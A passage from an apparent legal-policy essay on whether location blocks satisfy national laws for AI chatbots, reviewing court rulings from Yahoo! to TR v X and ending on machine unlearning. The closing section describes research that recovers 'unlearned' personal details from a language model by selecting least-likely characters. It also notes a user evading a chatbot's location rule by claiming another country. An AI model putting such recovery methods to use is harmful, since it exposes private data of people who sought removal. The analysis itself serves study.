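Some abuse of other people may also be impulsive. Making a fake nude used to require finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image and posting it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues point out that a user on X could do all of this in one reply. About 80% of the users in their confirmed cases appeared only once. Some probably did it more than once, since the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, but others may have acted on impulse. A local rule could stop many of these impulsive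 users while barely affecting the nine most active users.

### Which rules need company

A local block suits rules that protect users from what a chatbot tells or shows them, including rules on self-harm, therapy and children's exposure to sexual material. It works best if the law covers all the popular services, so that blocked users can't switch to an equally harmful one. A local block also suits rules on what residents may read, such as Turkey's ban on insulting the president, because Turkey can restrict what people there see without any other country adopting the rule.

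Intimate images require both local and wider rules. A local block can reach a former partner or a classmate, who is the most likely threat for many victims. One way to reach strangers abroad is for other countries to adopt the same rule. If enough countries did this to raise r from 0.5 to 0.95, the share prevented in the table would rise from 12% to 23%. If providers then applied the rule to everyone, so that a VPN no longer helped, the share would reach 38%. The other way is to base the rule on where the victim lives, as the Amsterdam court did.

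For cyberattacks and weapons, even a rule shared by most countries leaves a gap, because a skilled user can connect through any country that hasn't adopted it. To close that gap, providers would have to restrict the dangerous capability for users in every country, perhaps with exceptions for people they have checked. The restriction would still lose much of its value once an open-weight model had the same capability.

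Governments also have a weak incentive to act alone on these harms. A German rule against AI-assisted hacking would restrict people in Germany, but many victims of hackers there may live elsewhere. Germany would pay to enforce the rule while other countries received much of the benefit, and it would still depend on foreign governments to restrain hackers abroad who attack Germans.

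## When have courts accepted a location block as enough?

Every location block lets some people through, so a company that relies on one may still be breaking the law, depending on how much leakage a court will tolerate. The main rulings concern auctions, search results, a video and a diary rather than AI, but a judge deciding whether a chatbot's location block satisfies a national law will probably start from them.

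### Yahoo! and the experts' 70%

In 2000, people in France could open Yahoo!'s American auction site and browse Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such objects is an offence in France, and a Jewish students' union and an anti-racism league took the company to court. In May, a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo! to "dissuade and make impossible" access to the auctions. Yahoo! replied that it had no technical way to keep French users out, so the judge appointed three experts to check, including Vinton Cerf, an early architect of the internet.

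The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), which Gomez issued that November, reproduces the experts' calculation. They asked the French association of internet access providers how many of its members' connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French. The answer was 20.57%. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. A survey had found that 87% of people who went online from home used a member of the association. So:

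share identifiable as French = 0.87 × (1 − 0.2057) ≈ 0.69

The experts rounded this to 70%. The estimate is cautious in treating every customer of other access providers as impossible to locate. But it is based on home users, and many large companies ran private networks that hid where their staff were.

Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, wanted Yahoo! to ask everyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality on their honour. They estimated that the address check and the declaration together would identify nearly 90% of French users, which implies that about two-thirds of the French users the address check missed would tell the truth. Cerf objected that users could lie, and asked why people all over the world should have to answer questions about their location because of a French court order.

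Gomez thought the plan workable and noted that Cerf had accepted the experts' figures at the hearing. He gave Yahoo! three months to comply or owe 100,000 francs for each day after that, about $13,000 according to *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites* (Tagliabue, 2000). He also told the company to check where purchases were going. A buyer in Paris could lie about being French but would still need to give a real delivery address to receive a medal.

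Yahoo!'s own practices counted against it. The company already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it could hardly argue that it couldn't locate them. It also banned auctions of human organs, drugs and live animals, which showed that it could keep items off the site.

In May, Gomez demanded that Yahoo! make access impossible, but in November he accepted measures that perhaps one in ten French users could get past. He didn't explain why that was tolerable. He remarked that banning Nazi objects altogether would cost Yahoo! very little, so he may have seen the block as the least he could accept. One of Yahoo!'s lawyers told Tagliabue that the company regretted having to use "measures that won't be effective".

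In 2001, an American court refused to uphold the order against speech that was legal in the United States. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2004 because the lower court lacked jurisdiction, according to the case archive of the digital-rights group EFF.

### Google and the right to be forgotten

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, recognised what people now call the right to be forgotten. Its *Google Spain* ruling lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from search results for their name. This is called delisting, and the page itself stays online. The right can apply even if the page is lawful and does the person no harm, but not if the public has a strong enough interest in finding the information, for instance because of the person's role in public life.

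The dispute that followed was about where Google had to remove the links. Suppose a woman in Lyon gets an old article about her bankruptcy delisted. Google at first removed such links only from its European versions, such as google.fr, so a neighbour could still find the article by going to google.com. In 2016 Google offered to hide the link on every version of the site from anyone whose IP address appeared to be in France, so the neighbour would need a VPN to find it. An employer in Brussels could still find the article on google.com, and one in New York could find it with an ordinary search.

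France's data protection regulator, CNIL, had demanded since May 2015 that Google delist links on all versions of its search engine, for all users. It considered the location block incomplete and fined Google €100,000 (Blocman, *Right to be forgotten*, 2016). CNIL argued that the right to privacy could not depend on the "geographic origin of those viewing the ..." (quoted in Fortune). Bloomberg Law's *French Data Protection Authority Orders Fine of 100,000 Euros Against Google Inc* (2016) lists CNIL's practical objections. People in France could use a VPN, people near a border could often connect to a foreign network, and the woman's contacts abroad could see the link without any workaround.

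A better block could partly answer the objections about VPNs and borders. It could not answer the objection about contacts abroad, because blocking results for searchers in France does not hide them from people in New York. The regulators in Britain and in Spain, where the *Google Spain* case began, still indicated that Google's offer would probably satisfy them.

Google asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the fine, and that court put the question to the CJEU. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the CJEU accepted much of CNIL's argument. It held that worldwide delisting would fully achieve the law's aim of protecting people's data, and that a search made outside the EU can have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it. EU lawmakers would therefore be entitled to require worldwide delisting.

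But the lawmakers had not done so. Many countries don't recognise a right to delisting, or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information. Nothing in the wording of EU data protection law suggested that the lawmakers wanted to impose the European balance elsewhere. The law gives European regulators procedures for making joint decisions, but none for deciding how far a delisting should apply outside the EU. The CJEU concluded that EU law did not "currently" oblige a search engine to delist worldwide.

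Google still had to do more than it had offered in 2016. In principle, it had to delist the link for searches from every EU country, so the employer in Brussels would no longer see the article. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the link through a search for the woman's name. The judges took this standard from earlier copyright cases and left the French court to decide whether Google's measures met it. Those measures included a new system that sent users to the version of the site for the country they appeared to be in.

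Under the judgment, EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide delisting. A national regulator or court may therefore order it after weighing the person's privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards.

CNIL tried to defend its fine with this argument and failed. The Conseil d'État annulled the fine on 27 March 2020 (Blocman, 2020, *Annulment of CNIL’s demand that Google apply de-referencing to all its geographical extensions*) because no French legislation allowed delisting to reach beyond the EU and CNIL had not weighed the competing rights before imposing it. CNIL could weigh those rights in a future case, but only parliament could pass the legislation. The case produced the standard that a location block must seriously discourage searchers, but the Conseil d'État does not seem to have decided whether Google's block met it.

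### The stabbing video in Australia

In April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop, Mar Mari Emmanuel, during a sermon in a church in New South Wales. An 11-second video of the attack spread online, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, asked the large platforms to take it down. Some removed it everywhere, but X agreed only to block 65 posts for users with Australian IP addresses.

eSafety had sent X a formal notice under Australia's Online Safety Act, which obliges a company to take "all reasonable steps to ensure the removal" of the material. The Act treats material as removed when no user in Australia can access it. eSafety argued that a significant number of Australians use VPNs and could still watch the video. X apparently didn't dispute that only worldwide removal would stop all of them, but it argued that no reasonable reading of the Act required this.

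In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with eSafety about what counts as removal. The Act refers to people's physical location, not their internet addresses. A woman in Melbourne who connects through a relay in Singapore is therefore still a user in Australia, and X has not removed the posts as long as she can open them.

Kennett nonetheless rejected eSafety's demand, because the Act requires only reasonable steps. The judge held that the test was whether the law could reasonably require X to delete the posts, given the expense, the technical difficulty, the time allowed and the other interests at stake, not whether X could justify deleting them as its own decision. X could easily have justified that, since other platforms had deleted the posts and no American law prevented it.

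Kennett decided the matter on the basis of those other interests. eSafety's reading would have let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see on social media, including people with no connection to Australia. Kennett thought this clashed with comity, the principle that a state's courts avoid governing matters that properly belong to another state. Each country's government should ordinarily decide what X may show people there. The Australian parliament would have needed to state clearly that it was giving a regulator such power.

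Experts on American law for both sides also agreed that no US court would enforce an order to take down the posts, and Kennett was reluctant to make an order that X could ignore. With more effort, people could still find the video on other platforms, so even full compliance by X would not have kept it from anyone determined to watch it.

The ruling carries less weight than a judgment after a full trial. Kennett was deciding whether to extend a temporary injunction, in force since 22 April, that ordered X to hide the posts from all its users. He heard argument on a Friday and ruled the following Monday. No trial followed, because eSafety dropped the case and moved the dispute to an administrative tribunal. The tribunal resolved it on 11 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, with orders that both sides had agreed to. eSafety said it preferred to wait for a government review of the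 Act.

The judge held only that X did not have to remove the posts worldwide, not that its location block was enough, though X welcomed the end of the case as a victory for free speech. X could have done more without removing the posts worldwide, such as hiding them from known VPN addresses or from accounts with an Australian phone number or payment card. iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X* reports that the regulator had been considering VPN access to X shortly before it dropped the case. At a trial, the argument might well have turned to such measures, and X would have found it harder to call all of them unreasonable.

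### Anne Frank's manuscripts

Parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts remain in copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, because they were first published in 1986 and the Dutch kept an older rule for such works. The copyright has expired in Belgium and several other EU countries. In 2021, a group of Dutch and Belgian institutions published a free scholarly edition in Dutch on a website owned by an association registered in Belgium.

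The site blocked visitors with Dutch IP addresses. Visitors from elsewhere saw a list of the countries where the work was out of copyright and had to click a green box to declare that they were in one of them, or a red box if they were not. The Anne Frank Fonds, which owns the copyright, sued. Dutch readers were the natural audience for an edition in Dutch, and any of them could reach it by using a VPN and clicking the green box. Two Dutch courts rejected the claim, finding that the publishers had made reasonable efforts, and the Dutch Supreme Court then asked the CJEU for guidance.

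Under EU copyright law, the publishers in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* would infringe the Dutch copyright if they communicated the work to the public in the Netherlands. On 9 July 2026, the CJEU held that they do not communicate it to that public, provided that an "effective" technological measure keeps Dutch users out. Those users are then not part of the public that the publishers address, even if some of them get round the block.

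A measure need not be perfect to be effective. The national court must decide whether it is proportionate, which means asking whether it suits its purpose, whether it goes further than necessary, and whether another measure would protect the copyright about as well while interfering less with lawful use. The court also considers cost, practicality, the current state of technology and the ways around the block. The CJEU indicated that a location block would be enough if it is "state of the art", and left the Dutch court to determine whether this one is. The fact that a VPN can defeat the block is not decisive "in itself and in all circumstances".

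The judges were largely concerned with readers in Belgium. If the mere existence of VPNs made every block ineffective, the publishers would have to take the edition down or put it behind a login, and Belgians would lose free access to a work that is in the public domain there. Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* points out that the longest copyright term in any member country could then in practice apply across the EU. The CJEU accepted that a login might protect the copyright better, but thought it would probably upset the balance between the owner's interests and the public's.

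The judges held that a declaration, such as the one made with the green and red boxes, cannot count as an effective measure because it depends entirely on the user's honesty. They did not object to adding one to a working block. Gomez had trusted users' declarations far more in 2000, when honest answers accounted for roughly 20 of the 90 percentage points in the experts' estimate.

The judgment doesn't define "state of the art". The judges accepted that even the best block can fail against a VPN, but they left open whether a website must at least refuse addresses widely known to belong to VPN companies, as streaming services do. The phrase also suggests a standard that rises over time. A lookup in a free database might have been enough when the site opened but not a few years later.

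If the Dutch court finds the block inadequate, the publishers will be responsible for the infringement. The CJEU held that VPN companies will not be responsible, because they supply a lawful tool and do not play an indispensable role in giving people access to the work.

### Applying the rulings to AI

| Case | What the company had to do | Was a location block enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! (2000) | "Dissuade and make impossible" access from France | Yes, combined with declarations of nationality and checks on delivery addresses |
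| Google v CNIL (2019) | Prevent or "seriously discourage" access by searchers in the EU | In principle, if it covered the whole EU and worked well enough |
| eSafety v X Corp (2024) | Take "all reasonable steps" to remove posts for everyone physically in Australia | Undecided, though X did not have to remove them worldwide |
| Anne Frank Fonds (2026) | Use an "effective" technological measure | Yes, if it is "state of the art" |

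None of these courts required a block that nobody could get past. That part of the reasoning should carry over to AI fairly well, because it rests on reasonableness and proportionality, which European and Australian judges apply in many areas of law. A provider that locates its users competently and keeps its methods up to date has a decent argument that it isn't in breach just because a few people get around the block with VPNs.

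No court has said how many people can get around a block before it stops being enough. The Dutch Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the public's willingness and ability to use a VPN matters, but got no direct answer. Ways around a block do count in judging its effectiveness, though, so evidence of mass evasion could presumably still lead a court to reject one. For instance, Bao and colleagues found that Chinese scientists used ChatGPT at least as much as scientists in countries where OpenAI allowed it. A European judge who saw figures like that could reasonably doubt that the block seriously discouraged scientists, though it might still have discouraged other people.

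The courts also considered whom a stricter rule would harm. The CJEU protected Belgian readers, and Kennett protected X users abroad, because they were doing nothing illegal in their own countries. People in Indiana may lawfully use the kind of AI therapist that the man in Chicago wants, so a provider could make the same argument against any demand to withdraw the feature everywhere. The argument is much weaker for sexual images of children, because hardly any country permits them and there would be few lawful users to protect. Comity would still be a reason for a court to hesitate before issuing a worldwide order.

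Other parts of the *Anne Frank* judgment are specific to copyright. Dutch copyright protects its owner only against what happens in the Netherlands, so a block on Dutch users stops almost exactly what the law forbids. By contrast, a state-of-the-art block on Dutch users of Grok could pass the CJEU's test and still not protect the woman in Utrecht whose abuser lives in Texas. The ruling on VPN companies is also specific to copyright, because it depends on what counts as communicating a work to the public. A government that wanted to make VPN companies responsible for evasion of an AI rule would need a separate law, which this judgment would not obviously prevent.

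The Australian ruling depends heavily on the word "reasonable" in one statute. Illinois's ban on AI therapy has no such word limiting what a provider must do. If an Illinois court read "the public in this State" as Kennett read "end-users in Australia", the ban would protect a Chicagoan using a VPN. A court might read an allowance for reasonable efforts into the act, but a company would be unwise to count on it.

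*Google v CNIL* rests on the absence of a wider duty in EU data protection law in 2019, so lawmakers could change the result by writing one into an AI law. The facts also matter, because the case concerned links to pages that may be lawful. The Amsterdam court that ruled on Grok applied the same EU regulation to a company whose own product was making unlawful images.

The CJEU's treatment of the green and red boxes has the most direct consequence for chatbots. It suggests that a model that takes the user's word for their location would fail the *Anne Frank* test, though no court has decided this. One example is a chatbot that asks whether the user is in Italy and believes the answer. Another is a service that looks up the address correctly and tells the model in its standing instructions that the user is in Italy, but lets the model drop the Italian rule if the user claims to be in Switzerland.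 Even if the lookup is state of the art, the block depends on the user's honesty. A provider can avoid this by enforcing the rule in ordinary code that the conversation can't change.

AI also raises a problem that none of the four courts faced. A website that knows a visitor is in the Netherlands can easily and reliably withhold a page, but a chatbot that has located its user correctly must still recognise what the rule forbids. Even the best filter in the BabelSafe tests missed about half of the unlawful answers. A judge could extend the proportionality test to such failures by asking whether better filters exist at a bearable cost. Evidence about rival products would then matter a great deal, as Yahoo!'s ban on selling organs did in Paris. If xAI called its safeguards state of the art, for example, it would have to explain why rival chatbots refused requests that Grok fulfilled in Reuters'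 tests.

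## When have courts ordered removal worldwide?

In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because hiding some of the pages in Canada had not stopped the company's unlawful sales. It was the court's first such decision, according to Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*.

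### Google and the runaway distributor

Equustek, a small firm in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. In 2011 it sued its distributor, Datalink. Equustek said that Datalink had relabelled an Equustek product, then used Equustek's trade secrets to build a rival device and sent it to customers who had ordered Equustek's. Judges issued several orders against Datalink, but it left the province and kept selling from an unknown location.

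Nobody accused Google of wrongdoing. Google told Equustek to get a court order forbidding Datalink to do business online, and promised to remove specific pages once Equustek had the order. Google then removed 345 pages, but only from searches on google.ca, and Datalink moved its material to new pages. In 2014 a British Columbia judge, Justice Fenlon, ordered Google to stop showing any part of Datalink's websites in search results worldwide.

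Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges upheld the order. Justice Abella wrote for them that a court with authority over a company can control the company's conduct anywhere in the world if the order wouldn't work otherwise. Fenlon had compared Google to a warehouse that ships a manufacturer's goods. A court can order the warehouse to stop shipping, even though this also cuts off customers in other countries.

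Abella gave two reasons why an order limited to Canada would fail. Most of Datalink's sales were to buyers abroad, and Canadians could still find the sites through Google's foreign versions. The second reason is weaker now, because a block based on the searcher's apparent location, like the one Google offered France in 2016, would hide the sites from most Canadians whichever version they used. But foreign buyers could still find the sites, and every sale to one of them could cost Equustek money.

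Google also accepted that Equustek was suffering irreparable harm, and it didn't claim that removing the sites would cause it significant expense or inconvenience. But it argued that the order might offend comity, since a foreign court might have refused to make it or foreign law might forbid Google to obey it. Abella called this "theoretical" because Google had not identified any law it would have to break. If Google found one, it could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order.

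The two dissenting judges, Côté and Rowe, agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should have declined to, mostly for reasons other than the order's worldwide reach. They objected that Equustek had obtained more than it originally asked for, without a trial, and had not sought a final judgment for about five years. They also said that judges would have to keep updating the list of sites, that people could still find Datalink through other search engines, links or email, and that Equustek could have pursued the company's assets in France.

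Their point about other search engines is an example of displacement. It was weaker here than it would be for a chatbot because both sides accepted that Datalink's business wasn't viable unless its sites appeared on Google.

### The ruling from California

Google then asked an American court to block enforcement of the Canadian order. In *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred Equustek from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States. Davila relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. Datalink had provided the information on its sites, and the Canadian order would have made Google liable for not removing links to it.

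The ruling decides much less about worldwide orders than people often assume. Equustek filed no opposition, so Davila heard only Google's side. Davila saw no need to address Google's other arguments, that the order violated the constitutional right to free speech and international comity. Law360's *Google LLC. v. Equustek Solutions Inc. et al* records that Google asked later that month for the bar to become permanent. Davila granted the request in December.

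Davila's ruling left Google free to keep complying with the Canadian order, as it had all along. Google went back to court in British Columbia and asked a judge to lift the order. The judge refused in April 2018, roughly because American law protected Google from being forced to delist the sites but didn't forbid it to do so.

Section 230 may also be less useful to an AI company. It covers information "provided by another", such as a web page that Google links to. If Grok makes a fake nude from an ordinary photograph, xAI would have to argue that the user provided the nude, which is much harder than arguing that Datalink provided the content of its own website.

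### The insulted politician

In 2016 a Facebook user in Austria shared an article about the Green party's policy on refugees and called one of its leaders, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop spreading the post, and Facebook disabled access to it in Austria. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed a worldwide order that also covered copies of the insult.

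On 3 October 2019, nine days after its ruling on Google's delisting, the CJEU held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* that the EU's directive on electronic commerce sets no territorial limit on removal orders. A national court may therefore order removal worldwide, as long as it stays within "the relevant international law". The order may cover identical posts, and also posts that convey essentially the same message if Facebook can find them without judging each one itself.

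This fits the delisting ruling, which also left worldwide removal open. But the judges in the Facebook case didn't explain what international law permits, which is the hard question. The Austrian Supreme Court ruled in Glawischnig-Piesczek's favour in 2020. Her case is an awkward example for supporters of worldwide orders, because countries disagree widely about how rudely people may speak of politicians. The US constitution would protect most insults of this kind.

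### The image that X blocked only in Canada

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act lets people ask the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles some disputes more cheaply than a court, to order websites to take down intimate images shared without consent. The Act covers realistic altered pictures, including AI-generated deepfakes. By the time recent amendments took effect, the tribunal had resolved 389 of the 486 applications it had received since January 2024, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

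One applicant was a transgender woman known publicly as TR. CP24 (2025) reported that an account on X kept posting a picture altered to put her head on a masculine body. In March 2025 the tribunal ordered internet companies, including X, to remove and delete the image. X instead hid it from users throughout Canada because, it said, it couldn't block by province. Even this local measure therefore applied beyond British Columbia.

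In *Re X Corp* (2025), Eric Regehr, vice-chair of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, fined X the maximum of C$100,000 for failing to remove an image after being ordered to. X had argued that a province's authority ends at its borders. Regehr treated this as a challenge to the Act's constitutionality, which the tribunal has no authority to decide, so Regehr had to presume that the Act was valid.

Regehr didn't rely on *Equustek*. The worldwide order against Google in that case was based on a judge's general power to grant whatever injunction is fair, whereas the order against X was based on a statute. If the statute allowed worldwide removal, the remaining question was whether the province had the power to pass it.

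X had acted quickly each time TR reported a post, and Regehr accepted that its block had probably reduced the number of people who saw the image. But Regehr wrote that, for TR, "geofencing is really not a solution at all." TR still knew that most of the world could see the image, and people in Canada could legally and easily get round the block with a VPN.

In November 2025, X asked the province's Supreme Court to quash the penalty, and the province joined the case to defend the Act. A year later, the court had not published a decision.

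Meanwhile TR asked the tribunal for a second C$100,000 penalty because the image was still up. Regehr refused on 2 November 2026. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that X brought much more detailed evidence this time, including an affidavit from an expert on American law. The expert said the image would be legal in the United States and that American courts had refused to enforce foreign orders about online content.

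Regehr still found that X had not complied with the strict terms of the order, but decided that X had made "every reasonable effort" to comply by blocking the image in Canada. The tribunal's rules list that effort as one factor to consider before imposing a penalty. Much like the Australian judge in the stabbing video case, Regehr reasoned that ordering deletion in other countries would in effect govern a foreign company's operations abroad.

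Reports differ on whether the first fine was reversed. The Canadian Press (2026), in *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined*, says that Regehr reversed it. Steacy's more detailed account describes only the refusal of a second penalty, with X's challenge to the first still in court. Steacy's version is more likely to be right, because TR's application concerned a new penalty.

X is therefore breaching TR's order, but the tribunal won't punish it for that, at least on this evidence. The two decisions differ largely because of how X argued them. In 2025 it typed a few lines into an online form and ignored invitations to add more. By the end of the second case it was claiming about US$119,000 in legal fees from TR. Regehr refused to award the fees, partly because doing so might deter other victims.

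### Does the injury stop at the border?

The main argument for worldwide removal is that the victim keeps suffering while people abroad can see the material. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, made this argument when the province joined the case against X. "Blocking access only within our borders is not enough," she said, according to The Canadian Press. Regehr's first decision relies on much the same idea, since much of TR's distress came from knowing that people could still see the material.

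The argument is good, but it applies differently to the cases. Equustek's loss from foreign sales was financial, and a court could roughly estimate it. TR's loss is harder to divide by country. The people whose opinion matters most to her may live in Canada, where the block hides the image from most of them. But she may have relatives in Seattle or a future employer in London, and a block doesn't relieve the fear that somebody who knows her will see the image abroad.

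The same account kept posting the image, so TR had to keep searching for it and reporting it. She would have had to do this even if X had deleted every post worldwide, until X suspended the account or found a way to recognise the image.

Supporters of worldwide orders also argue that people can get around country-level blocks. Regehr treated VPNs as a point against X in 2025, and the judges in *Equustek* worried about Canadians using Google's foreign versions. But a block that people can get around is mainly a reason to demand a better one. It justifies removal everywhere only if the better block would also fail, and nobody gave the tribunal evidence of how many Canadians had used a VPN to see TR's image.

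### Who decides for everyone?

In its November 2025 petition, X made the most familiar argument against worldwide orders. If every country's courts can issue them, X argued, people everywhere will see only what "the most restrictive country in the world" allows. A hostile government could demand the removal of a Canadian prime minister's statements.

This argument is different from the argument that a company might face conflicting laws, where one country forbids what another requires. None of these cases involved such a conflict. Google could delist Datalink without breaking American law, and X could have deleted TR's image, as it already does with posts that break its own terms of service. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* separates what Canada may demand from what X should do on its own platform. A person can deny that Canada may demand worldwide removal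 and still think X should remove such images as a matter of ordinary decency.

The rest of X's argument is fairly strong. A Turkish court has already blocked some of Grok's posts in Turkey for insulting the president. If that court ordered xAI to stop Grok from insulting the president anywhere, xAI would want to reply that a country may decide only what people there can see. A Canadian court that has just ordered worldwide removal would find it hard to support that reply.

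But X overstates the danger when it says the strictest country would govern everyone. That would happen only if companies obeyed every order, and X itself didn't obey this one. The real risk is that companies would tend to obey the countries where they have the most to lose, which may not have the best laws.

Local blocks also have a drawback, because they divide the internet. Eric Goldman's *US Court Protects Google From Canadian Court’s Delisting Order* (2017) said "There is, in fact, no single 'Internet' any more" and described search results that differ from country to country as the best outcome still available. That division seems tolerable when countries disagree about insults or trademarks. But people who depend on a search engine or a chatbot may not notice that someone across the border is getting a different answer.

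Courts can limit the danger by ordering worldwide removal only of material that nearly every country forbids. This works well for sexual images of children and reasonably well for Datalink's goods, since Google had accepted that most countries would probably treat the sale of pirated products as wrong. It works less well for intimate images, because two countries can both condemn a kind of image and still disagree about a particular picture. The United States has the TAKE IT DOWN Act, yet X's expert said that TR's image would be legal there.

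### Can a company just ignore the order?

Another objection is that worldwide orders are futile because courts elsewhere won't enforce them. The Australian judge in the stabbing-video case gave this some weight, and X's expert raised it in British Columbia. *Equustek* is evidence against it. The California court refused to let anyone enforce the order in the United States, but Google obeyed it. Google had advertising and search business in British Columbia and could not easily avoid the court there.

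X disobeyed, perhaps partly because the penalty was small. Under the British Columbia rules, an organisation can owe up to C$5,000 a day, with a cap of C$100,000 for each penalty order. At the full rate, X would have reached the cap in 20 days. Regehr counted about three months of disobedience, so for most of that time the penalty could not grow until TR brought another application. C$100,000 is a small expense for a company of X's size, and apparently less than X spent on lawyers to avoid paying it a second time.

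So a worldwide order can still be useful even if a foreign court refuses to help enforce it, as long as the company has something to lose in the country that issued it. A developer with no business in British Columbia could ignore the tribunal.

### What separates the cases

The table sets these decisions beside the delisting and stabbing-video cases, in which a company did not have to remove the material worldwide.

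| Case | Legal basis | Would other countries forbid the same thing? | Did the company have to act worldwide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equustek (2017) | A judge's general power to grant fair injunctions | Mostly | Yes |
| Google v CNIL (2019) | EU data law, silent on removal outside the EU | Many would not | No |
| Glawischnig-Piesczek (2019) | Austrian law, with no territorial limit in the EU directive | Often not | EU law left it to the Austrian courts |
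| eSafety v X Corp (2024) | A statute requiring "all reasonable steps" | Not the United States | No |
| TR and X (2025) | A statute allowing orders to "remove" and "delete" | X gave no evidence | Yes, with the maximum penalty |
| TR and X (2026) | The same statute, with "every reasonable effort" relevant to penalties | Not the United States, according to X's expert | The order still said so, but the tribunal imposed no new penalty |

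Statutory wording matters, but it doesn't settle the result. British Columbia's legislature empowered the tribunal to order an internet company to remove and delete an image. That is far clearer than anything in EU data protection law, and in 2025 it was enough. A year later, with the wording unchanged, Regehr interpreted the rule about reasonable efforts as allowing for the interests of other countries. The legislature could expressly require X to delete such images worldwide and state that a location block is no excuse, but the government's list of the recent amendments includes no such provision. Even with one, X could argue that the province had exceeded its constitutional powers.

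The judge's general power in *Equustek* was more flexible. It let the Canadian courts consider that a narrower order had already failed. Datalink had ignored the orders against it, moved its pages when Google removed them, and kept selling abroad. TR could show that her image was still visible abroad, but not how much harm that caused. X could show that it had blocked every post she reported. A court asked for a worldwide order will probably want to know what a local one has achieved.

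The Canadian judges also had little reason to worry about people abroad, because removing Datalink's sites only deprived foreign searchers of a way to buy goods built on stolen secrets. People abroad may have a legitimate reason to want to see a video of a stabbing or an article about a bankruptcy. TR's image has no obvious value to anyone in another country, so the objection to deleting it is almost entirely about who has the right to decide.

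That difference could help victims of AI. An order that forbids Grok to make sexual pictures of TR, for users anywhere, would take almost nothing from people outside Canada. The Amsterdam court's order protects everyone living in the Netherlands in much the same way, though xAI would find it harder to recognise millions of unnamed residents than one named woman. But a court that ordered xAI to switch off Grok's image editing for everyone would have to explain why people in other countries should lose a tool they use lawfully on their own photographs.

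## Can a model forget a person in one country only?

The woman in Lyon had an old article about her bankruptcy delisted, but her neighbours may still learn about the bankruptcy from a chatbot. The provider can withhold the information from users in France, much as Google hides a link. The model can't forget it in France alone, though, because it still holds the information if a user in New York can get the answer from it.

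A search engine keeps an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists web addresses under the words that lead to them. To delist the article, Google only has to hide one entry from searchers in the EU. The rest of the index stays the same, and Google can restore the entry later.

A language model has no separate entry for a woman's bankruptcy. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software slightly adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. An article about the bankruptcy slightly changes a great many parameters, which also help the model write about other people and subjects. Engineers can't normally identify the parameters that store the bankruptcy, let alone make them apply in only one country. A provider can instead change the whole model, filter its answers, or filter the web pages it reads before answering.

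### Changing the model

The most thorough remedy is to remove every document about the bankruptcy from the training data, train a new model from scratch and switch users to it. To limit the change to the EU, the provider would have to keep the old model running everywhere else.

Retraining a large model for one person would cost far too much, but a company can leave that person's data out of its next model. This doesn't change a model already in use. DPC (2026), a decision of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint that ended with the company promising to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs.

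Unlearning is a cheaper method that alters a finished model. The provider gives the model questions about the person and adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers less likely, while using other text to preserve its general abilities. The change also affects every user of that copy. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a method that confines the changes to an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. A provider could in principle load the adapter only for users in the EU, but the original parameters would still contain information about the bankruptcy.

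Recent tests suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to recite these details perfectly, then used five unlearning methods to make it forget some of them. After one method, the model answered postcode questions with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting.

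The researchers then tried to recover the postcodes. A model gives each possible next character a probability and normally writes a likely one. Unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking. So the researchers considered only letters or digits, whichever the postcode format required, and took the least likely one each time. This recovered about 97% of the characters in the "forgotten" postcodes, though the test covered only five people.

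Another method trained the model to reply that it didn't know. The researchers recovered much of that information by making the model choose its most likely answer in the right format. In the table, 0% means the model gave the correct detail every time.

| Detail | Average error after unlearning | Average error after the recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
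| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

When Hu and colleagues trained a model without the details in the first place, the same techniques did no better than chance. One unlearning method resisted recovery fairly well, though a wider search still beat random guessing. The settings that best resisted recovery generally also did the most damage to the model's other abilities.

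Anyone with an open-weight model could repeat this attack, but an ordinary ChatGPT user couldn't, because a chat window doesn't show the probabilities of characters the model didn't write.

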